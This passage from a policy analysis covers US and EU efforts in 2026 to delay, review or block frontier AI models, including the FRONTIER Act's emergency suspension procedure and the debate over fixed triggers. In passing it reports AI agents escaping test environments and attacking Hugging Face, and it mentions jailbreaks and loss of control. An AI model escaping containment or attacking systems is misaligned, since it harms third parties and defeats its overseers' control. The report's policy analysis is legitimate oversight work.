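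The administration ended the restriction on 8 July by approving a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI linked the delay to the "cyber Executive Order framework" then in preparation, so the threat category was presumably cyber. Officials did not announce a test result when they asked for the delay or when they ended it.

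No law required OpenAI to wait, and review under the June order was voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but a reasonable one, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight will probably not treat a request from the same government as optional.

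The administration's opponents are not alone in this view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release, also concluded that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing regime.

### The August framework and the clearinghouse

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline and went over it with selected companies on 4 August. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would receive the details. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information (2026).

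Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does. Several officials, rather than a single office, take part in the review. Companies are to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to the public version but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

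The reported definition may be broader than the order, which asked for a threshold of cyber capability. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, as some of the order's critics wanted, or it could loosely describe the classified cyber benchmark. A developer whose model is good at biology but poor at hacking would need to know which meaning applies, as would the health officials who might have to respond.

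Excluding open models is harder to defend. Review before release is most valuable for a model that nobody can recall afterwards, yet the framework reportedly applies only to models that their developers can restrict or switch off. The administration may have feared slowing American open models while Chinese ones spread freely. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies the government was considering adding open-weight models to the framework.

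The cybersecurity clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, has the least controversial legal basis of these measures because participation is voluntary and no one has to rule on whether a model is dangerous. Its funding is less certain. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury's 2027 budget request did not specifically include money for the clearinghouse. It also warned that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

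| US measure | Category | Legal power | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request over Mythos, April | Cyber | None | There was no formal order to lift |
| Controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June | Cyber in the reports; military-intelligence diversion in the letter | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | A new evaluation of diversion risk, after added safeguards |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | Presumably cyber | None | The administration's approval on 8 July |
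| Review framework, August | Cyber, possibly other national security risks | Executive Order 14409; voluntary | Still in place |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse, July | Cyber | Executive Order 14409; voluntary | Still in place |

### Europe's inquiries

The European Commission has concentrated on the summer's test incidents. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August, the AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale, whereas the White House had no statute to cite in April.

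Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because its research exemption applies to the tests, but this is disputed. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, so much depends on whether a test is classified by what the company planned or by what actually happened. The exemption is also a weaker defence if the model was already on sale when it was tested.

The Commission should settle this point even if it finds no violation. If the reporting rules depend on what a developer planned, a developer with a badly built test environment might escape them because the environment was supposed to be secure.

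### Bills to put the power in law

In its June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block dangerous models, provided that it came from a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Several proposals in Congress would create such a power, including the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act discussion draft and the MONITOR Act.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published in early June. The draft would have developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). CAISI would license private organizations to check those plans (Rep. Trahan's office, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). Federal testing of models would be voluntary (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier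 AI Goes Federal*). The draft would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years. One critic quoted by Roll Call said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill kept the draft's core and added a power to stop a model.

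The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same minimum level of harm, but its weapons provision also covers help with a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available. The bill would therefore probably cover the hospital attack that California's definition missed, although it does not define "cyber weapon" and a court might hesitate to apply the term to a set of instructions.

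The bill also removes the injury requirement from two kinds of reportable incident. Theft of a frontier model's weights would count even if nobody had used them, and loss of control would count even if it caused no casualties. Developers would have 72 hours to report. OpenAI's escaped agents would probably have qualified, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control" either.

Most testing would be private. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish information about its risks. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike with a capability threshold, a very useful model could pass with a level of danger that would fail a less useful one. A verifier that found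 an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The power is quick:

1. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer gets advance notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
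2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days.
4. Each renewal, for up to 90 days more, requires a new finding.

A model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the first renewal. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

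These rules would have improved on the June letter by requiring Commerce to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and inform Congress within three days. But the controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so one provisional order could have covered them entirely. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to such an order before a final one replaced it, and the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and rescissions.

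The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That appears to rule out another letter like June's. But an official could still argue that the reason for a restriction was diversion to foreign intelligence services, the reason Commerce gave the first time. The courts would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

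The bill has two more gaps in the models it covers. Its emergency orders apply only to models above the compute threshold, so they would not cover a small specialized biology model. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise that threshold but not lower it, even as training became more efficient. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the bill would partly displace, so state officials could not easily fill either gap with their own reporting or audit rules.

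In the autumn, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill with a duty of care, which would require companies to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Cruz described the dangers as "biological or nuclear threats", a narrow description given the cyber incidents that summer.

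Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. Her principles, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), come closest to matching each danger with a suitable tester. A committee aide suggested that national security experts test for biological and nuclear weapons risks, and that outside groups test for deception and escape from test environments.

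| Proposal | Dangers | Who tests | Who may block, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June | Catastrophic risk | Developers and licensed verifiers; federal testing is voluntary | No emergency power |
| FRONTIER Act, July | CBRN and cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evasion of control | Developers; licensed verifiers for the largest | Commerce Secretary, at once, for 45 days and then 90 at a time |
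| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks, September | Catastrophic risks; Cruz names biological and nuclear | Still disputed | The government, before release |
| Cantwell's principles, October | Loss of control, escape from tests, unsafe self-improvement, biological and nuclear weapons | Government and outside groups, continuously | Not yet specified |

### Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgement

The June episode is the best argument for fixed triggers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, rather than a formal test or an agreed threshold. Developers could not have prepared for it, and customers lost a product they had built into their work. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had designated a supply chain risk. A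 published standard would have let outsiders check whether officials were treating Anthropic like its competitors.

The Center for American Progress warns that an administration with the power to choose trusted partners could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the current arrangement has no public rule against it. Londoño (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, has also criticized the secrecy.

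Defenders of discretion can reply that the science does not yet support precise rules. A Semafor columnist compares today's tests to aviation safety in the 1920s and suggests that the government is hiding little because the methods do not exist yet. Definitions also take time. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, officials had still not settled which incidents count. If Commerce had to wait that long for a definition of a dangerous model, developers would release several generations of models in the meantime.

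Discretion is also better suited than fixed rules to unexpected risks. A capability threshold applied before release would not have caught a jailbreak discovered afterwards, and a list of known jailbreaks would always be out of date. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, and that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos.

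This supports a short emergency power, but not secret criteria for every release. Routine decisions can use fixed triggers where good tests exist. For cyber capabilities, the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that concern it under a temporary export-control classification, as Mayer Brown suggests, so that developers would know whether their models were affected. Loss of control has no accepted measurement, so officials would have to rely more on judgement, which makes a time limit and written reasons more important.

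The FRONTIER Act partly provides this combination, but its main trigger is vague. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A model could present a risk today of a disaster years away, so the definition hardly limits the Secretary to emergencies. If the Secretary has published methods for judging a risk, a final order must include an assessment that applies them. But the emergency section does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary who wants more discretion would have a reason not to publish them.
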